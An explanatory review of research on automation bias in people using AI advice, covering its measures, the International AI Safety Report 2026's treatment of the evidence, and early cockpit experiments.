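# Automation bias in human use of AI advice: how strong is the evidence?

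## What is automation bias, and how is it measured?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The output can be an alarm, a route on a map, a diagnosis or a chatbot's answer. Researchers first described the tendency in aviation and later documented it in hospitals, and many now study it in people who work with artificial intelligence (AI). In serious decisions, AI mostly gives advice and a person decides. Berger, Analytis and colleagues note in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) that rules such as the European Union's AI Act call for human oversight of high-stakes uses. Such oversight does little good if the person in charge tends to accept bad advice.

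The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues formally defined automation bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...". *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes this definition. In other words, people accept the machine's answer instead of looking into the question themselves.

A camera's automatic exposure is usually right, but it can fail in snow, where experienced photographers override it, as Fok and Weld mention in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). Suppose a skier sees on the screen that a white slope has come out grey, but keeps shooting on automatic because the camera is normally right. The skier is discounting visible evidence that the setting is wrong.

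In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. That percentage helps to determine whether a sample holds enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. The participants first estimated alone, then two weeks later estimated the same images again with an AI model's prediction on the screen. In 38 of the 560 aided assessments, a participant whose first estimate was on the correct side of the 25% threshold for DNA sequencing switched to the wrong side, in line with a wrong prediction.

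### Commission, omission and some neighbouring ideas

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error means acting on automated advice that is wrong, as when a doctor prescribes an unsuitable dose because the software proposed it. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a doctor overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs because no alert appeared. The two can overlap when a system labels a scan "normal". If the label is wrong, a doctor who agrees has both accepted wrong advice and missed a problem the system did not flag. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias is reportedly strongest in this situation.

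The same article separates automation bias from automation complacency, which is a lapse in monitoring. People are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are handling several tasks, and when they are near the end of a shift. Automation bias can occur even when a person studies the evidence closely and sees that it points to a different answer, but still accepts the machine's.

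Anchoring is the tendency to shift a judgment towards a piece of information seen earlier, whatever its source and even if it is irrelevant. Someone who would have guessed 20%, sees "40%" and settles on 30% has moved towards an anchor without accepting the advice. Anchoring overlaps with automation bias, and Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring on a machine's prediction as one facet of it. But random numbers can anchor people too, so a shift towards the AI's figure is weak evidence of any special deference to machines.

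Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and warn against treating one as a measure of the other. A worker may have to use a system they distrust, and another may report high trust only because the system tends to agree with them. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot establish automation bias. Neither can a well-founded habit of relying on a good tool, because "bias" implies that people rely on the tool more than the evidence warrants. Most of the difficulty in measuring automation bias comes from having to show that the reliance is excessive.

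### Four outcomes of advice

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can accept or reject it, which gives the four combinations named in the table below. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged the prices of used cars with help from an AI system that was right in 75% of cases. The percentages are the share of decisions in each combination among participants who saw only the system's overall recommendation.

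| | The AI's advice is right | The AI's advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person accepts it** | Correct reliance (50.8%) | Overreliance (14.1%) |
| **The person rejects it** | Under-reliance (24.2%) | Justified rejection (10.9%) |

In this vocabulary, overreliance describes only the act of taking wrong advice, and automation bias is one possible explanation for it. Under-reliance may be explained by algorithm aversion, a general reluctance to use advice from algorithms.

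The table leaves out what the person thought before seeing the advice. Suppose someone would have answered wrongly alone, the AI gives the same wrong answer, and the final answer is wrong. Raees and Papangelis show that traditional scoring counts this as overreliance, although the advice may have changed nothing. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) concludes that researchers cannot infer reliance when the first answer and the advice match. Many experimenters therefore ask for an answer, show the advice, and then ask again. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor framework and used it to study human advice long before AI. Of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used some version of it.

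### The main measures

The simplest measure is the share of wrong advice accepted:

share of wrong advice accepted = wrong recommendations accepted / all wrong recommendations

In the used-car group it comes to 14.1 out of 25, or 56%. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) calls the same quantity "undercorrection", because its participants were asked to correct an AI's suggestions. The paper pairs it with "overcorrection", the share of right suggestions that people marked as wrong. Measuring both is useful because a participant who rejected every suggestion would have a perfect undercorrection score of zero but an overcorrection score of 100%.

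A stricter measure looks for damage that the advice plausibly caused. A negative consultation is a case in which a person's correct first answer changes to a wrong one after they see the advice:

negative consultation rate = correct first answers changed to wrong ones after wrong advice / all aided cases

The pathologists' rate of negative consultations was 38 out of 560, about 7%. The 560 cases include all those in which the prediction was right, where no negative consultation could occur, and all those in which the participant was wrong from the start. The 7% is therefore not the rate at which wrong predictions swayed experts who had started out right. Estimates of tumour cells also vary a good deal, and no group made both rounds of estimates unaided, so a few of the 38 reversals might have happened without any AI. Rosbach and colleagues also counted 29 positive consultations, in which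 a right prediction led someone to correct a mistake.

Adding the two kinds of change gives the switch rate, which leaves correctness aside:

switch rate = answers changed to match the advice / first answers that differed from the advice

Some researchers divide by all cases instead, which gives a much lower figure for the same behaviour. The pathologists crossed the threshold to join the AI in 67 of 560 assessments, or 12%. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) classes the switch rate as a descriptive measure, because it records how much people rely on advice but not whether they should. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows arithmetically that people can follow advice at the same rate and differ widely in accuracy. If an AI is right in two-thirds of cases and people follow it in two-thirds,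 they score 100% when they overrule it only where it is wrong, and 33.3% when they overrule it only where it is right.

For numerical estimates there is no clean line between accepting and rejecting, so researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the adviser as a share of the distance between them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

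A person who starts at 20, hears 40 and ends at 30 has a weight of advice of 10/20, or 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it outright gives 1. Moving away from the adviser gives a negative value, overshooting gives a value above 1, and when the first estimate already equals the advice the formula divides by zero. Researchers often clip stray values to the range from 0 to 1, which can distort the average. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that cannot leave that range:

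|final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

But this measure ignores direction, so someone who overshoots the advice can receive the same score as someone who stops short of it.

The pathologists averaged 0.51 on this variant, which Rosbach and colleagues describe as moderate anchoring. They cite work suggesting that a weight of about 0.5 is generally sensible when the adviser is well-intentioned and independent, and that people usually move only about 30% of the way towards outside advice. By that standard the pathologists' average was close to sensible, though they were still pulled towards the AI's predictions when those were poor. An average can also hide differences between people. A value of 0.5 may mean that everyone moved halfway towards the AI's figure, or that half the participants adopted it and the other half ignored it.

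### When accepting wrong advice is reasonable

These measures don't show whether a person was foolish to accept the advice. Suppose an AI answers 85 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A person working alone gets 61 of those 85 right, and 9 of the 15 that the AI gets wrong, for a total of 70. If the person instead accepts every recommendation without thinking, they accept all 15 wrong ones, which is the most extreme overreliance possible by the first measure above. But their score rises to 85, because they gain 24 correct answers and lose only 9.

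In another version of this example, the AI is wrong in half the cases, as in many experiments, but the person's skill stays about the same on each kind of question.

| | AI right in 85 of 100 | AI right in 50 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone, where the AI is right | 61 of 85 | about 36 of 50 |
| Person alone, where the AI is wrong | 9 of 15 | 30 of 50 |
| **Person alone, total** | **70** | **about 66** |
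| Right answers gained by always following | 24 | about 14 |
| Right answers lost by always following | 9 | 30 |
| **Always follows the AI, total** | **85** | **50** |

The follower behaves identically in both columns, but is 15 points better than the unaided person in the first and 16 points worse in the second. The negative consultation rate also rises from 9% to 30%, with no change in anyone's psychology.

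A little algebra makes the pattern general. Berger and colleagues split the accuracy of an advised person into the cases where person and AI are both right, the cases where the person is right and resists wrong advice, and the cases where the person is wrong and takes right advice. They assume that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it. Write *a* for the share of right advice that a person accepts when it contradicts their own answer, and *b* for the share of wrong advice accepted in the same situation. With the AI right in 85 cases,

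score = 61 + 24*a* + 9(1 − *b*)

Someone who could always tell which side was right would have *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and would score 94, missing only the 6 questions that both person and AI get wrong. Someone who cannot tell at all accepts right and wrong advice equally often, so *a* = *b* = *r*. Their score is 70 + 15*r*, which rises the more often they follow the AI. If the AI is right in only 50 cases, the score is 66 − 16*r*, which falls the more often they follow it. Whether following helps such a person depends on who is usually right when the two disagree. The AI is right in 24 of 33 disagreements in the first version and in about 14 of 44 in the second.

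Fok and Weld call the usual standard "outcome-graded" because it treats accepting advice as appropriate if the advice turned out to be right. They propose a "strategy-graded" standard instead, under which reliance is appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the person, given what the person knew. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and their adviser is right 99.999% of the time. When unsure, the person should take the advice, yet under outcome grading that choice is inappropriate on the one occasion in 100,000 when the adviser is wrong. Outcome grading can also give opposite results for cases that nobody could have told apart. If two loan applications are identical and the AI makes the same forecast for both, one borrower may repay and the other default, so trusting the forecast would count as appropriate for one loan and inappropriate for the other.

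Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found that the usual standard can give contradictory results. In several experiments, people with AI advice did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they followed the advice too little. Yet most of their errors came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they followed it too much. The same contradiction can arise with the 100 questions. Suppose a person accepts the AI's answer in 20 of the 24 disagreements where the AI is right and in all 9 where it is wrong. The person scores 81. Of the 19 errors, 15 come from accepting wrong advice and 4 from rejecting right advice, so the diagnosis would be overreliance. But the person would score 85 by following the AI every time.

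Guo and colleagues avoid the contradiction by splitting the shortfall in two. They define the reliance level as the probability of siding with the AI when it disagrees with the person, and compare it with the level that an ideally rational decision-maker would choose with the same information. Reliance loss is the points lost by following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss is the points lost by following it in the wrong cases. In the example, a perfectly rational person who could spot every error would side with the AI in 24 of the 33 disagreements. Someone who also sided with it in 24, but picked them at random, would have exactly the right reliance level, so all of the shortfall would be discrimination loss. That person would score about 81, less than the blind follower's 85.

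The argument assumes that all mistakes are equally serious, but a missed tumour is far worse than a needless second look. It also assumes that people know roughly how accurate the AI is. And, as Fok and Weld acknowledge, a team that follows the AI only because of its good record can never outperform it. A photographer who knows that automatic exposure is usually right but fails in snow has a better policy than one who knows only that it is usually right. Following the AI because of its record is also a problem for oversight. The follower who scores 85 is behaving sensibly on the available information but adds nothing as a safeguard, since the AI alone would also have scored 85.

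The AI's error rate matters when interpreting these studies, and the experimenter often chooses it. In the used-car study the AI was wrong in 25% of cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment in which the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Beck and colleagues scored their participants on seven suggestions, four of them wrong, so anyone who accepted everything would have scored 43%. Researchers have a good reason to make errors this common, because if wrong advice were rare, each participant would see too little of it for them to measure its effect. But deferring to the AI works poorly in such experiments, and participants may have formed the habit in settings where it worked well. Accepting wrong advice therefore does not by itself prove bias. The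 case is stronger when people followed the advice despite having contrary evidence in front of them or reason to know that the system was unreliable.

### Telling right advice from wrong

The score formula above treats the ability to tell right advice from wrong as something separate from the overall willingness to follow. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, puts a number on each. Treat wrong advice as the thing to detect. Let *H* be the share of wrong advice that a person rejects (the hit rate) and *F* the share of right advice that the same person rejects (the false-alarm rate). Then

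*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well the person distinguishes wrong advice from right, and is 0 if they can't do so at all. The criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence the person needs before calling advice wrong. A high value means they are reluctant to object, and a negative value means they object readily.

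In a hypothetical example, Anna rejects 84% of wrong advice and 50% of right advice, while Ben rejects 50% of wrong advice and 16% of right advice. Both have a *d′* of 1, which means they are equally good at telling wrong advice from right. Anna looks far more careful if judged only by the share of wrong advice accepted, which is 16% for her and 50% for Ben, but this is because she is readier to call advice wrong, with a criterion of −0.5 against his 0.5. If half the advice is wrong, each of them handles 67 of 100 recommendations correctly. If only 15% is wrong, Ben handles about 79 correctly and Anna about 55, because most of the advice she rejects is right.

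How ready to object should a reviewer be? *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard answer for people who check AI output. The reviewer should object when the signs of error are stronger than a threshold, and the best threshold is

(share right / share wrong) × (value of leaving right advice alone + cost of a false alarm) / (value of catching an error + cost of missing one)

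If 85% of the advice is right, and missing an error is as bad as objecting to correct advice, a reviewer should object only when the evidence is at least 5.7 times (85/15) as likely if the advice is wrong as if it is right. If half the advice is wrong, this threshold falls to 1. If 85% is right but catching errors matters ten times as much, the threshold is 0.57, and the reviewer should object on slight suspicion. Whether a high acceptance rate is correct or negligent therefore depends on how often the advice is wrong and how much those errors matter.

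The distinction changes how we interpret experiments. Some participants in the Mishra experiment saw separate assessments of the photographs and the car's specifications, with explanations, as well as the overall recommendation. They were more accurate than those who saw only the recommendation (66.9% against 61.8%) because they deferred more to an AI that was usually right. They accepted more of the right advice (77.4% against 67.8%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4% against 43.8%). In the terms above, *d′* barely differed (about 0.38 against 0.31), while *c* was clearly higher (about 0.56 against 0.31). Mishra and colleagues connect this to a "blind-adherence paradox" that earlier researchers had formalised. Accepting every recommendation would have given an accuracy of 75%, higher than any of their groups achieved.

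People's threshold can also shift while their accuracy stays the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some worked without AI, and others received AI recommendations that were right 70% of the time. Benk and Miller applied signal detection to the puzzle itself, so a "hit" meant finding a theme that was present. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. However, people with recommendations needed less evidence before they said that a theme was present, and those who knew more about the task shifted just as far. Measuring only accuracy would have missed this shift. The estimates are rough, because each person judged only ten sets in training and ten in the test. With so few trials, someone may catch every error or none, which makes *z* infinite. Analysts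 commonly avoid this by adding half a case to each count. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends this correction, along with pooling more items, which is the better remedy.

People can have low sensitivity without deferring too much. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on matters from skin cancer to fake videos, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI contradicted people's own answer, they took its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. These rates give a *d′* of roughly 0.4, with a clear lean towards rejection. Applied to the 100 questions, they give a score of about 76, which is better than the person would do alone but well short of the score from following the AI blindly. These figures cover only disagreements, so they aren't directly comparable with the used-car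 results, which include cases where people would have agreed with the AI anyway.

### What each comparison group can show

Every one of these measures needs something to stand against, and the choice of comparison decides which question an experiment can answer.

To learn whether advice did harm, researchers need an unaided baseline of people deciding without advice. In an omission error, for example, a doctor misses a dangerous prescription when the software gives no warning. The lack of a warning may have made the doctor less careful, or the doctor might have missed the problem anyway. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* compared participants' errors with correct software support, incorrect support and no support, and counted as automation bias only the errors in excess of those made without support.

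The baseline can be a separate group or the same person's first answer. The first answer is more informative because it shows what the advice changed in each case, and it is needed to measure negative consultations and the weight of advice. But asking for it may alter the behaviour under study, because someone who has just committed to an answer has already done some thinking and may be reluctant to change it. At work, the AI's suggestion is often on the screen before the person has formed a view. Experiments that ask for an answer first may therefore underestimate how far people defer to the AI in such settings.

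Comparing people's performance with wrong advice to their performance with correct advice measures how much they depend on the quality of the advice. The difference tends to look dramatic, but it combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from correct advice. Suppose people are right 80% of the time with correct advice and 20% of the time with wrong advice, a gap of 60 percentage points. If they score 50% alone, correct advice raises their score by 30 points and wrong advice lowers it by 30. If they score 25% alone because the cases are very hard, wrong advice lowers their score by only 5 points. Separating the harm from the help therefore requires an unaided group.

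Neither comparison shows that the *automation* is responsible, since people also follow bad advice from colleagues. To test this, experimenters give everyone the same advice and change only its stated source. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used a design of this kind with cadets at the United States Military Academy and members of the public. Respondents identified a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then revise their answer. If people accept wrong advice more readily when it is attributed to a machine, that is automation bias in the strict sense. If they resist correct advice more when it is attributed to a machine, that is algorithm aversion. If the stated source makes no difference, they are treating the machine like any other adviser. The wrong answers are just as harmful in that case, but trying to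 change people's beliefs about machines probably wouldn't address the cause.

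## What did the International AI Safety Report say about the evidence?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (the Report), by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), surveys what researchers know about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The series began after governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, asked for a shared body of evidence. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the series. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers of this second edition, published in February 2026. More than 100 experts took part, including a writing team of over 30 and an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The panel and other reviewers commented on drafts, but the writers had full discretion over the content and made no specific policy recommendations.

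The Report covers general-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind chatbots, which can do many kinds of task. It draws on evidence published before December 2025. Several of the experiments described above, including those by Rosbach and colleagues, Mishra and colleagues, and Benk and Miller, came out in 2026, too late to be included.

The International AI Safety Report covers automation bias in two paragraphs of a section on human autonomy and in a few sentences elsewhere. Its wording is firmer in some places than in others.

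### The wording

| Place in the Report | Statement about automation bias |
|---|---|
| Executive summary | "Early evidence suggests" that reliance on AI tools can encourage it |
| Key points of the autonomy section | People show it "in some contexts" |
| Heading of the passage | It "persists with new AI tools" |
| Text of the passage | Its size and persistence "appear to vary by task, interface, and accountability" |
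| Updates since the previous edition | Evidence of it in tasks done with generative AI "has accumulated" |

The cautious phrase in the executive summary covers two claims, that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and that it can encourage automation bias. Just above it, a sentence about employment also opens with "early evidence", though its verb is "shows". So the phrase looks like a general label for early-stage research on AI's social effects, rather than a judgment the writers reached by weighing the automation bias studies in particular.

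Taken literally, the summary's sentence that relying on AI *encourages* automation bias also means that people become more prone to the bias the more they use AI. For example, a clerk might check every AI summary of a letter in January and none of them by June. Researchers would have to follow clerks for months to establish that pattern. An experiment in which a clerk accepts one wrong summary shows only that people can display the bias. The passage in the autonomy section mostly supports this weaker claim. Bengio and colleagues note that there is little long-term research on how people interact with AI.

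The report also defines automation bias in two different ways. The summary defines it as a tendency to trust AI outputs without sufficient scrutiny, and the autonomy section as a tendency to rely on automated outputs too much "while discounting contradictory information". The second definition is harder to satisfy because it requires that people had contrary information and gave it too little weight. If an experiment gives participants no way to notice an error, their behavior could meet only the first definition. The first definition also does not specify how much scrutiny is sufficient.

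The word "persists" in the heading is ambiguous. It means that a bias known from older machines also appears with newer ones, not that the bias lasts in any one person or survives training and experience. The report touches on that second question only when it says that persistence appears to vary, for which it cites a single review from 2017, five years before ChatGPT's release.

The report cites no source for its firmest statement, that evidence "has accumulated". The neighbouring sentence about AI and mental health has several references and describes the findings there as still mixed. The works cited in the passage on automation bias show some accumulation, but not much. Of those with dates, three came out in 2025, after the previous edition: a preprint on doctors who used an LLM, a short piece on the burden of reviewing LLM-written text, and the preprint by Beck and colleagues.

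### How the argument runs

Bengio and colleagues discuss automation bias in the report's section on autonomy, which they describe as a capacity for self-rule. Autonomy requires authenticity, which means having one's own values and motives, and agency, which means being able to act on them. Both depend on competence, the ability to understand a situation, plan and regulate oneself. Automation bias harms competence by discouraging people from reasoning and checking. For example, a manager who approves every shortlist that hiring software produces still signs the decision, but may no longer be exercising their own judgment.

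The International AI Safety Report first cites evidence from aviation and monitoring tasks, where people using older automated systems made both omission and commission errors. It then says there is evidence of the same bias in "high-automation tasks" and in decisions made with AI, including medical diagnosis. It also cites a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both their text and their own opinions shifted towards the views the chatbot suggested.

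The writing study fits automation bias least well. Opinion questions usually have no correct answer for the chatbot to get wrong, so a shift in opinion can't count as overreliance in the sense used above. It could just as well be persuasion or anchoring. The International AI Safety Report seems to make this distinction, since it describes the study as showing "similar patterns" and not as a case of automation bias.

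The International AI Safety Report uses research on older automation to explain the causes of automation bias. People may overlook signs of an error, or they may believe that the machine's judgment is better than their own. A preference for mental shortcuts makes both more likely. The main example is an experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI.

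The passage does not discuss under-reliance, so readers cannot tell whether people over-rely on machines overall or are just poor at telling good advice from bad.

### What kind of sources support it

Bengio and colleagues cite 16 works in the passage.

| Subject or kind of source | Number | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Older automation | 4 | An experiment from 2000 and reviews from 2010, 2012 and 2017 |
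| AI in medicine | 4 | Studies from 2023 and 2024, a preprint from 2025, and a 2025 piece that is probably a commentary |
| AI and national security | 2 | A think-tank report and a journal study, both from 2024 |
| Other research on people using AI or algorithms | 4 | Three studies from 2019 to 2021 and the 2025 preprint by Beck and colleagues |
| Company literature review | 1 | A Microsoft review of overreliance on AI, from 2022 |
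| Writing with a chatbot | 1 | The study of shifting opinions |

The oldest of these, by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, tested whether holding people accountable affects automation bias. Research on automation bias was already under way in 2000, so "early" can only describe research on the bias in people who use modern AI.

The list is solid evidence that automation bias exists. The three academic reviews cover many experiments, though they probably share some, so they are not three independent confirmations. They also can't show how people treat LLMs. An alarm does one thing, and its operator can learn when it tends to fail. A chatbot answers questions on almost any subject in equally fluent prose, which gives its user fewer clues about where it is unreliable. That might make automation bias worse, but people who have often caught a chatbot inventing things might be warier.

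Only six of the cited works directly support the claim that the bias persists with new AI tools: the four on medicine, the writing study, and the experiment by Beck and colleagues. The report cites the two works on national security only for the definition, and the Microsoft review and the three studies from 2019 to 2021 for ways to reduce the problem. Its sentence about AI-assisted decisions is general, but all four references for that sentence come from medical publications. Doctors have long training and legal responsibility for the outcome, so results from them may not carry over to someone using a chatbot to plan a budget.

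The Report is about general-purpose AI, but only three of the 16 works are explicitly about LLMs or chatbots. These are the probable commentary, the preprint on doctors and the writing study, which concerns opinions. One of the medical studies tested AI suggestions for reading mammograms, a specialised task rather than a use of general-purpose AI.

The two newest experiments on the list are both preprints, and other researchers had had the least time to examine or repeat them. A preprint is a paper released before a journal has reviewed it. Preprint status alone is a poor guide to quality, and a large preprint can be better evidence than a small published study.

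The evidence cited in the International AI Safety Report strongly supports the claim that people sometimes defer too much to automated advice, but only tentatively supports the claim that they do so with LLMs. It isn't enough to estimate how often this happens or how much harm it does, and the report gives no such estimate. The phrase "early evidence suggests" is about right for LLMs but too weak for automation in general.

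### The stated gaps

Bengio and colleagues list "major evidence gaps" for human autonomy as a whole, which in their account also includes emotional dependence on chatbots, mental health and the quality of information. They do not grade the automation bias studies separately. They use the word "nascent" for research on whether AI use leads to cognitive offloading (handing mental work to an outside system) and whether this weakens critical thinking, not for the automation bias studies. The nascent research includes a survey of 666 people, in which heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a self-assessment of critical thinking, and a study of clinicians whose ability to find tumours without AI declined.

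Offloading work and automation bias can each occur without the other. Someone who does all their sums on a calculator may lose the skill of long division, but they make no error by trusting its answers. Someone else may work through a problem carefully and still defer to a machine that gives a different answer.

The first gap is that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in how people interact with AI, and find it hard to assess in practice. This matters less for automation bias, which has a widely used definition and several established measures, though the measures don't always agree. Researchers can count how many wrong suggestions people accept without first defining autonomy.

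Limited access to data on real use is a more serious problem. Outside researchers seldom see companies' records of what people ask chatbots and what they do with the answers, so they rely on experiments, in which they choose the task and often the error rate. Experiments can show that people accept wrong answers under certain conditions, but researchers need workplace data to learn how often those conditions arise on the job.

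The International AI Safety Report also notes that long-term studies are scarce, particularly of sustained or socially complex chatbot use, although the first ones are appearing. Without more of them, it is hard to tell whether automation bias grows or shrinks with experience. People might check less as they get used to a reliable system, or they might learn where it fails and check those places more. A study of a single session usually can't show whether a mistake comes from inexperience or habit.

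The last gap is in the evidence about effects on society. Some researchers argue that if people's decision-making skills decline, they will be less able to oversee AI in critical sectors, and that many small losses of autonomy could add up to wider disruption. Bengio and colleagues call these possibilities "highly speculative" and say methods for detecting them are lacking. Automation bias can make an individual supervisor a weak safeguard, but an experiment in which one person misses errors doesn't show that an institution has lost control of its decisions.

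### The evidence dilemma

The Report presents such gaps as part of an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules, while waiting for firm proof may leave people exposed to risks. Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to developers knowing things about their systems that outsiders don't. Slow institutions and competition between companies make it harder to resolve.

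Suppose a health ministry is considering whether to make doctors write down their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Acting now may slow down every consultation to prevent an error that turns out to be rare, but if the ministry waits five years, doctors may have formed habits that are hard to undo.

The dilemma is milder for automation bias than for some other risks in the Report. Researchers cannot experiment on AI systems that do not exist yet, but they can already test, at modest cost, how people respond to wrong advice from current models. Much of what they lack is access to records of real use, which companies or regulators could grant without waiting for the science to mature. The speed of change is still a problem, because by the time a study of one model appears, people may be using a more accurate one, and deferring to it may be more reasonable.

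### The previous edition and the UN panel

The first edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had no section on human autonomy. Its chapter on risks covered malicious uses, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as those to jobs, privacy and the environment. The nearest topic was "passive" loss of control, in which AI systems do not actively undermine human control. People gradually ceasing to check an AI's decisions would be an example. The edition described passive scenarios as having received "particularly limited study". Because it had no section on autonomy, there is no earlier assessment to compare with the 2026 statement that evidence "has accumulated".

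The project issues shorter updates between editions. The first, from Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, came out in October 2025, before the Report. Its highlights cover capabilities, safeguards, employment and models that behave differently under evaluation, but not automation bias. No later update appears to have changed the February 2026 judgment.

A United Nations panel has since covered some of the same ground. The General Assembly set up the 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025, and the panel published its first findings in July 2026 as the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel does not appear to use the term "automation bias", but it writes that users often take an LLM's confident language as a sign that its statements are reliable. It warns that people who don't understand what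 AI can do may "underuse helpful systems" or "overtrust unreliable ones", while the passage in the International AI Safety Report covers only one of these errors. The panel also writes that adding a human reviewer, whether at the end of a process or at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome.

The International AI Safety Report describes an experiment on the effects of relying on AI, involving nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than those without AI, but underperformed in a later assessment. A tutoring version that gave guided hints raised practice scores by 127% and reduced the harm to later performance. These results concern what the students learned, not whether they noticed the chatbot's mistakes, so they bear more on cognitive offloading than on automation bias.

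The United Nations panel lists the effects of AI on autonomy among the areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". Its members write that the evidence is "still emerging" and shows effects at particular moments but not how they build up over time. They also describe an evidence dilemma in almost the same terms as the International AI Safety Report.

This agreement with the Report is weaker support than it looks, because the two assessments come from overlapping groups and are not fully independent. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and at least two other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the Report. The panel also cites the Report repeatedly. According to the United Nations (2026), the panel will publish its first comprehensive report in 2027.

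## What was learned from cockpits and clinical software before modern AI?

Airlines and safety agencies pushed to automate cockpits because human error caused so many accidents. By the 1990s, onboard computers calculated fuel-efficient routes, flew the plane and checked for faults, and psychologists began to ask whether the computers were also creating new kinds of error. Linda Skitka at the University of Illinois at Chicago and Kathleen Mosier at NASA's Ames Research Center led much of this work. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes several of the experiments.

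### Pilots and students in simulated cockpits

*Automation bias*, a 1998 paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reported on pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which show flight information on computer screens. The pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, so they could make both omission and commission errors. Accounts of the error rates conflict. Goddard (2012), in *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, lists 55% omission errors and no commission errors for a study by Mosier's group dated 1997, apparently the same experiment. But a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gives a commission error rate of 100% for the 1998 paper, in which pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, so asking people afterwards is a poor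 way to find out whether they checked.

Neither set of figures shows how many events the pilots would have missed without automation. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment with 80 undergraduates that addressed this. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and respond when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for six others. The experimenters told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

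| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| **Correct responses to all 100 events** | **88.7** | **83.7** |

The first row is some of the best evidence for omission errors in this literature. Both groups faced the same six events with no prompt, so the aided students' extra misses must come from having had an aid the rest of the time. The commission errors have no unaided comparison, because the unaided students had no instructions from an aid to follow. But the aided students had a contradicting instrument on the screen and knew it was more trustworthy than the aid, so their commission errors meet the stricter test for bias set out earlier, which many later experiments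 do not.

Overall, students with the aid still gave about five more correct responses per 100 events, because it helped with the 88 ordinary ones. Whether it would be worth having in a real cockpit depends on which events the pilot misses.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested whether accountability reduces automation bias, in the 2000 experiment that the International AI Safety Report cites. Students who were told they would have to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias than students who were not accountable. Accountability for narrower things, such as speed or keeping the symbol on target, did not have the same benefit, which makes sense because someone who has to answer for speed has little reason to stop and check a gauge.

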